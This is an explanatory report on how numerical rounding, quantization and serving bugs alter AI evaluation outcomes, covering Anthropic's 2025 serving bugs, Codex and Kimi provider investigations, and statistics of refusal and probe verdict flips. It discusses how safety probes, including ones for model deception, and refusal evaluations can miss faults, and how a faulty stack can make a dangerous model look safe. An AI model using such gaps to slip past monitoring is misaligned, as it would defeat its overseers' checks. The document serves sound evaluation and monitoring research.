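The researchers measured the share of "dead" neurons, whose values stay close to zero on every input. In the first layer of the Phi-2 model, it was 21.51% at 16 bits and 21.46% at 4 bits. They also counted the neurons that contributed most to the model's answers on one dataset. In three layers of Mistral-7B, the count fell from 1,487 to 1,113, while in Qwen2.5-3B it rose from 4,693 to 4,942.

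These results are compatible with Duan's because a count doesn't show which neurons are involved. If 1,000 neurons are important before quantization and 1,000 different ones afterwards, the count is the same but a researcher's notes on the original neurons no longer apply. Totals can also hide a change within one layer. In Mistral-7B's first layer, the number of important neurons fell from 513 to 142.

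### Steering vectors hold up better

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations during generation to change its behaviour. Researchers often compute the vector as the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples, such as positive and negative sentences. If quantization adds average errors $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ to the two sets, the vector changes by

$$v'-v = \bar\delta_+ - \bar\delta_-.$$

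Steering vectors computed as the difference between mean activations on two sets of examples should be more stable under quantization than SAE features. Subtracting the means cancels any error the two sets share, and averaging over many examples reduces random error. Neither effect applies to a feature's value on a single token.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, found that features are quite stable under quantization. They computed vectors for sentiment and response length in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then compared each 16-bit vector with the quantized model's own vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 with NF4. The lowest value corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees.

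Bhandari and Wade computed a new vector for each quantized model, so they did not test whether the original vector would still work. Makarov (2026) ran that test in *One Vector or Many?*, using a method that makes a model's text less toxic by pushing different tokens in different directions. Makarov fitted the method on two full-precision models with about 2 billion parameters each and applied it to their NF4 copies. The copies' text was not significantly more toxic than when the method was refitted on the quantized models. However, the confidence intervals do not rule out an increase of up to 14% of the toxicity that remained after ordinary one-vector steering.

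However, a model's behaviour may change even if a direction stays stable. Makarov cites a 2025 study by Chhabra and Khalili in which the direction associated with refusal barely changed under 8-bit quantization. Quantization can still move a model's activations along an unchanged direction, which would shift the score of any probe that reads it.

### Methods without a test

No published study seems to have trained a safety probe on a 16-bit model and measured how many of its classifications change on a quantized copy. Khatri's experiments are the closest comparison, but they used only unquantized weights.

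There is also no direct test of whether circuits, which are groups of model components that together perform a task, survive quantization. Sathyanarayanan and Xu copied activations between runs to trace the damage that activation quantization does to retrieval, and found that it passes through a few dozen attention heads. This shows where the damage occurs, but not whether a circuit mapped at full precision still does the same job. *PAHQ* (2025) uses mixed-precision inference to find circuits faster, rather than to test whether they survive quantization.

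Duan leaves causal tests of SAE features to future work, so we don't know whether turning a feature up or down has the same effect in a quantized model. There also seems to be no such test for attribution graphs, which trace how features in one layer influence features in later ones. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the use of other common tools, including causal tracing and the logit lens, on quantized models as still preliminary. The logit lens reads a middle layer's activations as if they were the model's final output.

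## What did Anthropic's 2025 serving bugs show about silent failures?

A serving bug can do far more damage than rounding or quantization, often with no error message. In a silent failure, the server computes a response incorrectly, but the response looks normal.

The best-documented case is from August and September 2025, when three bugs overlapped in the systems that serve Claude. In early August, users began complaining about worse responses, but Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and published a detailed account on September 17.

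| Bug | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix deployed September 4, rollout complete by September 16 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25–28; August 25–September 2 | Not published |
| Faulty selection of the most probable tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates); rolled back September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | Not published |

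### Short requests on long-context servers

On August 5, some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for an upcoming one-million-token context window. Responses from these servers were worse, although Anthropic did not explain why. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent many more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

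The risk of misrouting depended on where a customer accessed the model. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, the share stayed below 0.0004%, so an evaluator who sent 1,000 prompts there would almost certainly have missed the bug.

Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. This concentrated the bad responses among fewer users. Some users had persistent problems while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period.

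### Thai words in English answers

The second bug came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on August 25. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain obvious syntax errors.

Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice in which Anthropic blamed a "rollout of our inference stack" for 56.5 hours of worse responses from Opus 4.1. The notice, which mentioned malformed responses and problems with tool calls, probably describes this bug, because the models and dates match. Willison adds that complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, which makes it harder for a company to know when to act on them.

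Anthropic rolled the change back and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. That test should catch a stray Thai word in an English answer but would not catch an English word that is wrong for the context.

### How a repair exposed an older fault

The third bug affected how TPU servers find the most probable tokens before they sample one. The model is split across chips that each calculate some of the probabilities, so the chips have to exchange data to sort the tokens.

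In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they deployed a workaround. They later traced the problem to mismatched precision. The models computed token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32. By default, the XLA compiler, which translates programs into TPU instructions, can convert some operations to fp32 for speed. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable ran at different precisions and sometimes produced different results.

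For example, suppose token A has a probability of 0.4003 and token B has 0.3996. An fp32 operation ranks A first. In bf16, both values round to about 0.4004, so they tie, and a bf16 operation may rank B first. Code that combines the two results could discard A.

In August 2025, Anthropic deployed rewritten sampling code that fixed the mismatch. Its engineers removed the December workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. This operation sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

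Ordinary batch-dependent rounding usually changes a token only when the top tokens are nearly tied, but this fault could remove the top token however large its lead was. A model's strong preference for refusing would therefore not protect against it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 95% to a token that begins a refusal, 4% to a token that begins an answer, and 1% to all other tokens combined. If the server drops the refusal token and rescales the rest, the answer token's probability rises to 80%. Anthropic did not report any such case.

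The fault was hard to reproduce because its results changed depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers first saw the problem in Haiku 3.5, then noticed user complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same cause. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

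While investigating, Anthropic found that exact top-k was no longer much slower than the approximate version. It switched to exact top-k, moved some more operations to fp32, and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It also warned that exact top-k could slightly change which tokens fall inside the top-p cutoff. So results from before and after the fix may differ a little, even for requests the bug never affected.

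### Why did the tests miss all three bugs?

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests before a change reaches all users. Engineers also spot-check the change and release it to a small "canary" group first. Anthropic concluded that its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude writes a syntax error, for example, it may read the error message, fix the code and still pass the test. Retries also hid most of the invalid tool calls in Jang and colleagues' telecom benchmark.

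Anthropic also said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. To see why noise matters, take the routing bug and suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 prompts that the model would normally pass, spreads them evenly over live traffic, and every misrouted request fails.

- At the initial rate of 0.8%, the evaluation would lose about 8 prompts.
- At the worst hour's rate of 16%, it would lose about 160.
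- On an unaffected research stack, it would lose none.

An evaluator would notice 160 failures but could easily overlook 8. If a model normally passes 90% of prompts like these, the random choice of 1,000 prompts alone gives its score a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.95$$

percentage points, which is larger than the 0.8-point loss. Reusing the same prompts removes this source of noise, but randomly sampled responses still vary. The calculation also assumes the worst case. If Claude recovered from three-quarters of the misrouted requests, the evaluation would lose only 2 prompts.

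Sticky routing makes a small effect even easier to miss. Suppose the evaluator splits the 1,000 messages into 50 conversations of 20 messages each, and the server that answers the first message answers all the rest. The expected number of misrouted messages is still 8, but the chance that none of the 50 conversations goes to a wrong server is

$$(1-0.008)^{50} \approx 67\%.$$

Two out of three such evaluations would find no bad responses. Most of the others would find 20, all in one conversation, which evaluators might dismiss as an oddity.

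Anthropic did not explain in detail why the canary releases failed to reveal the bugs. A small canary group may have rarely produced the batch sizes that triggered the top-k bug. The routing bug had been live for more than three weeks when the load-balancing change made it much worse. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that change, which it considered routine.

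Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation. Engineers had limited access to conversations, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the failures they needed to reproduce. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the problem look like random degradation.

Anthropic published no measurements of safety behaviour on the faulty servers, such as refusal rates or attack success rates, so we don't know whether the bugs changed how often Claude helped with harmful requests. But the incident shows that a developer can run safety evaluations as part of its normal checks and still serve users from a faulty stack for weeks.

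### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised better tools for tracing user-reported problems without weakening users' privacy.

Some outside engineers disagreed with this emphasis. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small component at a time. He noted that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results.

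Hearn's criticism seems strongest for the top-k fault. Comparing the approximate operation with an exact one at many batch sizes would make a missing top token obvious. But a test of the operation alone might have passed, because the fault depended on the surrounding operations. Testing top-k also wouldn't have revealed that requests were going to the wrong servers, so Anthropic probably needed both kinds of test.

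Outside evaluators also had to wait for accurate information. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, listed two resolved bugs but did not mention Opus 3, which Anthropic added on September 12. The log also gave September 4 as the end of the routing bug, although Anthropic later wrote that it did not finish rolling out the fix on its own platform until September 16. A researcher who discarded only the Sonnet 4 results collected up to September 4 might have kept some affected responses.

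### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding tool, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team ran evaluations on each type of hardware that served the model. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a statistical analysis of user retention gave this finding some support. OpenAI removed that hardware. The team published no scores, so we can't tell how large the difference was, but averaging over all the hardware would have diluted it.

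The team also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model can choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug led to token sequences that were unusual for the model, and the model sometimes switched languages in the middle of an answer. In one example, an English explanation of some code ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The Thai words in Claude's answers were a similar symptom with a different cause, so an evaluator can't identify the bug from unexpected languages alone.

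After comparing the tokens that reached the engine over several months, the team also found two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools, but concluded that they did not affect performance. Tibo attributes the complaints to several smaller problems and changes in how people used Codex, rather than to a single large fault.

During the investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a system on or off. Such flags can be a problem for evaluators because a service may process two people's requests differently even when both appear to be using the same one.

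### When other companies serve the same weights

The developer of the Kimi models had to investigate servers it did not control, because it publishes the models' weights and other companies can run them on their own stacks. After the release of K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these cases came from incorrect sampling settings, so the developer made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode.

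That did not account for everything. On one benchmark, Kimi found a stark difference between its official service and a third-party one, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread. Alongside Kimi K2.6, it released a set of tests to help users check a provider. The set includes competition mathematics problems with long answers, because these can reveal KV-cache bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. A safety evaluation that asks for one short reply per prompt could miss these problems too, although Kimi's tests do not measure safety.

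### Faults and reroutes outside the inference stack

Product changes can mislead an evaluator even when the inference stack works correctly. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another month of complaints to changes in the company's products and found that the API and inference layer were unaffected. An evaluator who tested Claude through the API would have missed all of these changes.

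One change was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning on every later turn too, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

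In another change, Anthropic told Claude to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing found no problem. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

A provider can also answer with a different model than the one requested. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, some requests to GPT-5.3-Codex may go to GPT-5.2 instead if automated systems detect possible cybersecurity work. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but someone testing the model's cyber abilities is much more likely to be rerouted than an ordinary user. Initially, only an alpha version of the Codex command-line tool notified users of the switch. A tester who missed it could have attributed GPT-5.2's answers to GPT-5.3-Codex.

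### How common are silent failures?

Serious failures at Microsoft were mostly obvious. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 high-severity incidents there between April and June 2025. About 74% produced a general server error (HTTP 500), and automated systems detected also about 74% before customers reported them. Only about 3% were invalid outputs caused by misconfiguration.

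*Ekka* (2026) collected 70 silent errors in the inference engines vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom, seen in 43.8% of them, was text that looked valid but scored worse on benchmarks. Kernel faults caused 24.5% of the errors. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a larger survey by Liu and colleagues, which found 929 bugs in five engines. More than 35% of those bugs did not cause a crash, but that figure includes bugs that made programs freeze as well as bugs that produced wrong outputs.

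These figures don't measure how often a user receives a silently corrupted response. *Ekka* selected silent errors, while Ranganathan and colleagues excluded less severe incidents. Both count only problems that someone noticed. A bug like Anthropic's routing error, which at first affected 0.8% of one model's requests and returned plausible text, could easily be missing from either count.

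## When does a difference between stacks invalidate a result?

Whether a difference between stacks matters depends on what people conclude from the test. If moving a model to another stack flips 20 verdicts out of 1,000, the refusal rate may barely change. But someone who quotes one of those 20 conversations as typical of the model could be wrong.

### An average score

An average is reliable if the stack's errors cancel. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 prompts flip, slightly more than the noise floors in *Exact on Paper*, and that each flip is equally likely to go either way. Each one adds 1 to the number of refusals or subtracts 1, so the net change has a standard deviation of

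$$\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$$

prompts, or 0.45 percentage points. The average survives even though 20 verdicts have changed. For a model that refuses about 90% of such prompts, the choice of which 1,000 prompts to use creates about twice as much uncertainty.

Errors don't cancel out if a setting biases every response in the same direction. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports an extreme case: one model scored 93.18% on a mathematics benchmark with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response and 0.08% with a limit of eight. The shorter limit cut off almost every response before it reached an answer.

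Commercial services sometimes cause a milder version of this problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, compared hosted copies of open-weight models with a reference, its own deployment of the official weights. Some services cut off GLM-5.2 before it had finished reasoning, and on the most restrictive ones it scored half the reference or less on a set of difficult academic questions. Most services that hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. In a safety test, a response that ends too early may contain neither a refusal nor any harmful help, but the judge still has to label it.

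### A verdict on one transcript

A transcript records what a model wrote on one stack on one occasion. If an incident report claims only that the model gave a particular user harmful instructions, it doesn't matter what another stack would have produced. A claim that the model would respond the same way again is less certain, because the response could differ on another stack.

Even when only 2% of verdicts flip between stacks, the alarming transcripts that people tend to quote may be much less stable than the rest. Suppose a judge labels 50 of 1,000 responses harmful, and moving to another stack flips ten verdicts in each direction. The harmful rate stays at 5%, but 10 of the original 50 harmful responses, or 20%, are now judged harmless, while only about 1% of the harmless ones are now judged harmful.

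Flips are also concentrated in close decisions. *Exact on Paper* found that 70% of the flips caused by features such as prefix caching occurred in the 10% of items where the top token had the narrowest lead. If 1.7% of all items flip, about 12% of the items in that group flip, compared with about 0.6% of the others.

### A comparison of two models

Suppose an evaluator tests model A on one stack and model B on another. If $a$ and $b$ are the scores the models would get on a common stack, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the shifts that the actual stacks cause, the measured gap is

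$$(a-b) + (e_A-e_B).$$

If each model's score shifts randomly with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, the difference between the two shifts has a standard deviation of about 0.63 points. Random flips could therefore produce a gap of half a point between the models, but not one of 5 points. Testing both models on the same stack removes the difference between the shifts only if the stack shifts both scores equally. Quantization often shifts similar models by different amounts, as Kaya found with 4-bit copies.

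A serving fault can also hide a real difference. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a service that did not receive the correct effort setting for gpt-oss-120b. The model performed equally well at all three reasoning-effort levels, so an evaluator could have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had to compare models across stacks for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. It accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through APIs but ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, using three types of NVIDIA GPU. It chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai, the developer, seemed to serve that version to users. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's API or other hosted services might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

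To check for serving errors, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science and a mathematics benchmark. This is good evidence that the stack didn't seriously damage the model's reasoning, but weaker evidence about refusals, which can change while ordinary quality measures stay almost the same.

Another difference in the safeguards tests was that CAISI ran the US models with their developers' filters turned on, whereas any filters that Z.ai applies on its API would not have affected CAISI's copy of GLM-5.2. The comparison is useful for someone deciding between a US company's service and a self-hosted GLM-5.2, but it doesn't show how the models would compare if all of them ran without filters, or if all of them ran on their developers' services.

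Some of CAISI's comparisons would be very hard to overturn by changing the stack. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, a gap too large for random flips to plausibly produce. But on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. They differ by about one question out of 198, so a small numerical change could reverse the order.

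CAISI's (2026) assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on larger gaps. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading US models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months. On CAISI's scale, the model's odds of solving a given task were about a third of Claude Opus 4.6's. If DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus would have about a 75% chance, and that difference is far too large for random rounding to explain.

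A serving bug is harder to exclude. CAISI checked its stack by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. The two models were a point apart on that test, but 14 to 17 points apart on tests of abstract reasoning, software engineering and hacking. A bug that appeared only in long agent runs could lower the software and hacking scores without affecting GPQA-Diamond, although CAISI reported no such bug.

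### An upper bound on a rare behaviour

If a test found no cases of a behaviour, random flips can't cancel out, because each one can only add a case.

Suppose a model shows a dangerous behaviour on 0.02% of prompts on the research stack, and an evaluator tests 3,000 prompts. The chance of finding no cases is

$$(1-0.0002)^{3000} \approx 55\%.$$

Now suppose the serving stack raises the rate to 0.1%. The same test on that stack would still find no cases with probability

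$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 5\%.$$

If ten million users' requests resemble the test prompts, they would produce about 10,000 cases instead of 2,000.

An evaluator who finds no cases of a behavior in 3,000 prompts on a research stack can be 95% confident that its rate on that stack is below about 0.1%. This bound doesn't apply to other stacks. If the serving stack raised the rate to 0.5%, more tests on the research stack would not reveal the increase.

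Even a direct comparison needs many prompts. With 3,000 prompts on each stack, the expected number of cases is 0.6 on the research stack and 3 on the serving stack. Finding none on the research stack and three on the serving stack would be weak evidence of a difference, because if the rates were equal, all three cases would fall on the same stack a quarter of the time. With 30,000 prompts on each, the expected numbers would be 6 and 30, and the difference would usually be clear.

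The same problem limits Kadadekar's test of whether other requests in a batch affect refusals. The test could not reliably detect a change of one percentage point. Kadadekar notes that small effects could matter on very busy services. If the rate of harmful answers rose by one point, a service would give 10,000 more of them for every million harmful requests.

Hosting can also limit how much evidence an evaluator collects. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of the evaluators' cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. The model's overall cyber score was based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, so it had a wider confidence interval than other models' scores.

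Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution (the ability to run any code on the target) in the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar problems, zero successes out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The result is therefore strong evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker than the best models, but much weaker evidence that it can't develop such an exploit at all.

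Serving faults make a model's failures less informative than its successes. A model that completes an attack while running on a faulty stack clearly has the ability, but a model that fails may have failed because of the fault. A faulty stack can therefore make a dangerous model look safe.

### An agent's whole trajectory

An agent uses tools over many steps, and the result of each action becomes part of its next prompt. CAISI's safeguards test on ExploitBench allowed up to 300 messages. If each message had an independent 0.5% chance of containing a different action on another stack, the chance of at least one difference would be

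$$1-0.995^{300} \approx 78\%.$$

An explanation of why an agent deleted a file at step 40 may therefore apply only to that run. The agent's success rate is more likely to carry over to another stack, because different sequences of actions can lead to the same outcome, but measuring the rate takes many attempts.

Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. One success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack. But if its true success rate is 10%, another ten attempts on the same stack would all fail 35% of the time. An evaluator who saw ten failures after moving the model to a new stack would therefore have little reason to blame the stack.

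Agent scores can also change for reasons that are hard to identify. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the later joint one. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference, which might come from the agent software or the scoring rather than the serving stack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, so it ranks above GLM-5.2 with either score.

Tool calls give a stack more ways to cause systematic errors. Artificial Analysis found that some services hosting gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a tool-calling benchmark, compared with 37% for its own deployment, and noted that services read and format tool calls differently. Small error rates can also add up over many calls. If an agent needs 50 correct calls in a row and can't retry, lowering each call's reliability from 99% to 97% lowers its chance of finishing from 61% to 22%. Retries would prevent some of these failures.

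### A claim about internal features

Suppose a researcher claims that a feature is usually more active when a model is being deceptive. The claim describes an average over many texts, so it should still hold if the batch size changes. Khatri's probes rarely changed their classifications when the text stayed the same.

The overall arrangement of the activations was also stable. Khatri compared sets of activations using CKA, a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, and found values of at least 0.995 at the end of the prompt. However, rounding noise tended to be larger in directions where the activations varied more, so we can't assume it is confined to directions that a probe doesn't use.

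A claim that a feature crossed a threshold at one token is more fragile than a claim about averages, because it holds on another stack only if the text is the same and the activation is far enough from the threshold. Claims about an activation's nearest neighbours are fragile too. Quantization can weaken even claims about averages by changing which tokens activate the feature. If the activations exceed the range of the number format, as Gemma's did in fp16, no claim about them can be tested on that stack.

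### Is this only sampling noise?

Evaluators often draw many random responses from a model and average the results. One might argue that rounding only adds a little more randomness, which the averaging removes.

This argument is good when the errors are unbiased. Suppose token A, with probability 50.1%, leads to a harmful answer, and token B, with probability 49.9%, leads to a refusal. If rounding swaps the two probabilities, greedy decoding goes from always giving the harmful answer to always refusing. With random sampling at temperature 1, the share of harmful answers falls only from 50.1% to 49.9%. An average over many sampled responses can therefore be much less sensitive to rounding than a single greedy response. Prasad and Pal's finding that temperature usually affected safety more than 4-bit quantization also supports the argument.

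Averaging doesn't remove a bias, however. If each run has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the stack adds a constant bias $b$, the typical error of an average over $n$ runs is

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

Abbas and colleagues estimated that 4-bit quantization raised harmful responses by 2.6 points in small models. Suppose quantization has the same effect on another model, and an evaluator tests the 16-bit version to predict the 4-bit version's rate, with a random error of 1 point per run. Going from one run to 100 reduces the typical prediction error only from 2.8 points to 2.6, so the extra runs mainly make the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate.

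The table compares the actual change in three models' refusal rates with the change that the same number of random flips would typically cause. The labels come from Abbas and colleagues' corrected keyword detector, applied to responses to 520 harmful prompts.

| Model | Labels changed by 4-bit quantization | Typical net change if flips were random | Actual change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
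| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.1% | 2.3 points | −18.5 points |
| Gemma-3-1B | 17.7% | 1.8 points | −6.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.2% | 1.0 point | +1.0 point |

The sampling-noise argument fits Qwen2.5-0.5B well but fails for SmolLM2-1.7B, whose refusal rate fell about eight times as much as random flips would typically move it. Detector errors could account for some of that fall.

Averaging repeated runs may also fail to remove the effects of bugs and wrong settings. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes surprisingly different scores for gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, even though each provider's result averaged 32 runs. Durner, in a blog post, cites scores about 10% lower on Amazon's and Google's services than on the leading provider's, and adds that later reports gave higher scores. With 960 answers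 per provider, random sampling would give each score a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so repeating the test made the difference between providers easier to see.

Durner also reports that security evaluation results for the smaller gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between Hugging Face's transformers library on a consumer GPU and vLLM on an H100. The two setups used different chips and engines, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

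Averaging over many responses doesn't make a claim about one transcript reliable. When an evaluator tests two models on different stacks, averaging can give a precise score for each model, but the measured difference between the models can still be wrong.

### The first large test of a flagship model

The first evaluations of a new flagship model often run on its least mature stack. Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and noted that developers usually fix serving bugs over time. Independent evaluators want results as soon as a model comes out, before developers have fixed many of these bugs. A new model may also need new kernels or run on a mix of chips that its developer has not used before.

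Repeated runs would help reveal these problems, but each attempt at the simulated network attack could use up to 100 million tokens, so ten could use a billion. With only one or two repeats, an evaluator can't estimate the noise floor well, which is why Rane's automated check rejected a server that had not changed.

Small differences matter most when a score is close to a threshold. Suppose a developer will add a safeguard if at least 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and changing the stack flips 20 verdicts, each equally likely to go in either direction. If the first stack produced 48 harmful responses, there is a 41% chance that the second would produce 50 or more. If the first stack produced 30, all 20 flips would have to be from harmless to harmful, which has about a one-in-a-million chance.

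Developers use evaluations to make decisions of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that the company's safety policy required no further testing for a model below its "notably more capable" standard. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.1 was below that standard relative to Opus 4, so it did not have to run new evaluations, but it ran some voluntarily. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used its test results to help choose the deployment and security standard. Decisions like these draw on many results, so one flip is less likely to change them. But a fault in a stack shared by all the tests could affect many results at once.

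Most of the controlled evidence on refusals and probes comes from models much smaller than these. Large models might be more stable if they make safety decisions by wider margins. But they may also write longer responses, run on more chips and use many experts, all of which create more opportunities for numerical differences to change the output. Epoch AI describes the effect of splitting a model across GPUs in different ways as measurable but small. That is reassuring about average capability scores, but it doesn't show how often individual refusals or probe verdicts would change.

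Interpretability research has the same gap between small models and flagships. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Findings from these tools apply to the model as it ran on the stack where researchers collected the activations, and may not hold on every stack that serves users.

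## How can evaluators detect or remove the difference?

Comparing the final answers of two stacks mixes two effects. The stacks compute slightly different numbers from the same text, and once a token differs, they are also processing different text. An evaluator can isolate the first effect by feeding both stacks the same tokens, chosen in advance.

### A comparison on identical tokens

1. Build each prompt with each stack's own chat template and compare the token IDs. This catches errors like Ollama's extra start marker, which the later steps would bypass.
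2. Generate a response to each prompt on the research stack and save its token IDs.
3. Feed the saved prompts and responses to both stacks. At every response token, record the log-probabilities and, if the stack allows it, the activations at several layers.
4. Repeat step 3 on each unchanged stack with different batches and cache contents, to measure how much each stack differs from itself.
5. Let both stacks write their own responses with the same settings and random seed. Where two texts first split, check how far the top token was ahead.

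Step 3 can add a difference of its own, because an engine usually scores a finished text in one prefill pass but generates text one token at a time. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making serving engines reproducible, points out that scoring in one pass changes how the engine groups the stored keys. It can also miss a bug that occurs only during decode, so supplying the saved response one token at a time on both stacks is better if the engines permit it.

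Three quantities are useful to compare. One is the largest logit difference. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the evaluator should first subtract the logit of the research stack's top token, $a$:

$$\max_v \big|(z_v-z_a)-(z'_v-z'_a)\big|,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the logits on the two stacks. If this is smaller than the top token's lead, greedy decoding picks the same token on both.

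KL divergence measures the change in the whole distribution. If $p$ and $q$ are the two stacks' probabilities for the next token,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the research stack gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The divergence is about 0.0008 if the serving stack gives them 58% and 42%, and about 0.08 if it gives them 40% and 60%.

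The formula requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, but many servers return only a few. If the research stack sampled the saved text at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, the average of $\ln p(y_t)-\ln q(y_t)$ over the sampled tokens $y_t$ estimates the same divergence. It needs only one log-probability per sampled token from each stack, but measuring a divergence as small as 0.0008 takes roughly 100,000 tokens.

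The relative distance used in Khatri's probe study works well for comparing activations because the evaluator can calculate it layer by layer and see where a difference begins.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The token IDs differ | Chat template or tokenizer |
| Small differences that vary with the batch and shrink about eightfold when both stacks switch from bf16 to fp16 | Rounding |
| Larger differences that repeat for the same text and remain when the arithmetic runs in fp32 | Quantized or otherwise different weights |
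| A jump at one layer, or only at certain text lengths or batch sizes | A faulty kernel or cache, or a hook in the wrong place |
| Matching log-probabilities, but different tokens where the lead was large | A sampling bug or hidden setting |

These patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, rounding can change which expert the model selects, causing a jump at one layer. Recording which experts ran would distinguish this from a faulty kernel.

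In earlier measurements, KL divergence was about 0.0006 between two engines running a dense model and about 0.11 after typical 4-bit rounding. Changing the batch size in bf16 shifted activations by about 1%. These values are a rough guide, but they vary between models, so the results of step 4 are a better baseline.

The precision of the reported log-probabilities also matters. In *Exact on Paper*, vLLM returned them at bf16 resolution, and the smallest lead within a response was exactly zero for 38% of items. Some of those ties may have been small gaps that bf16 could not represent.

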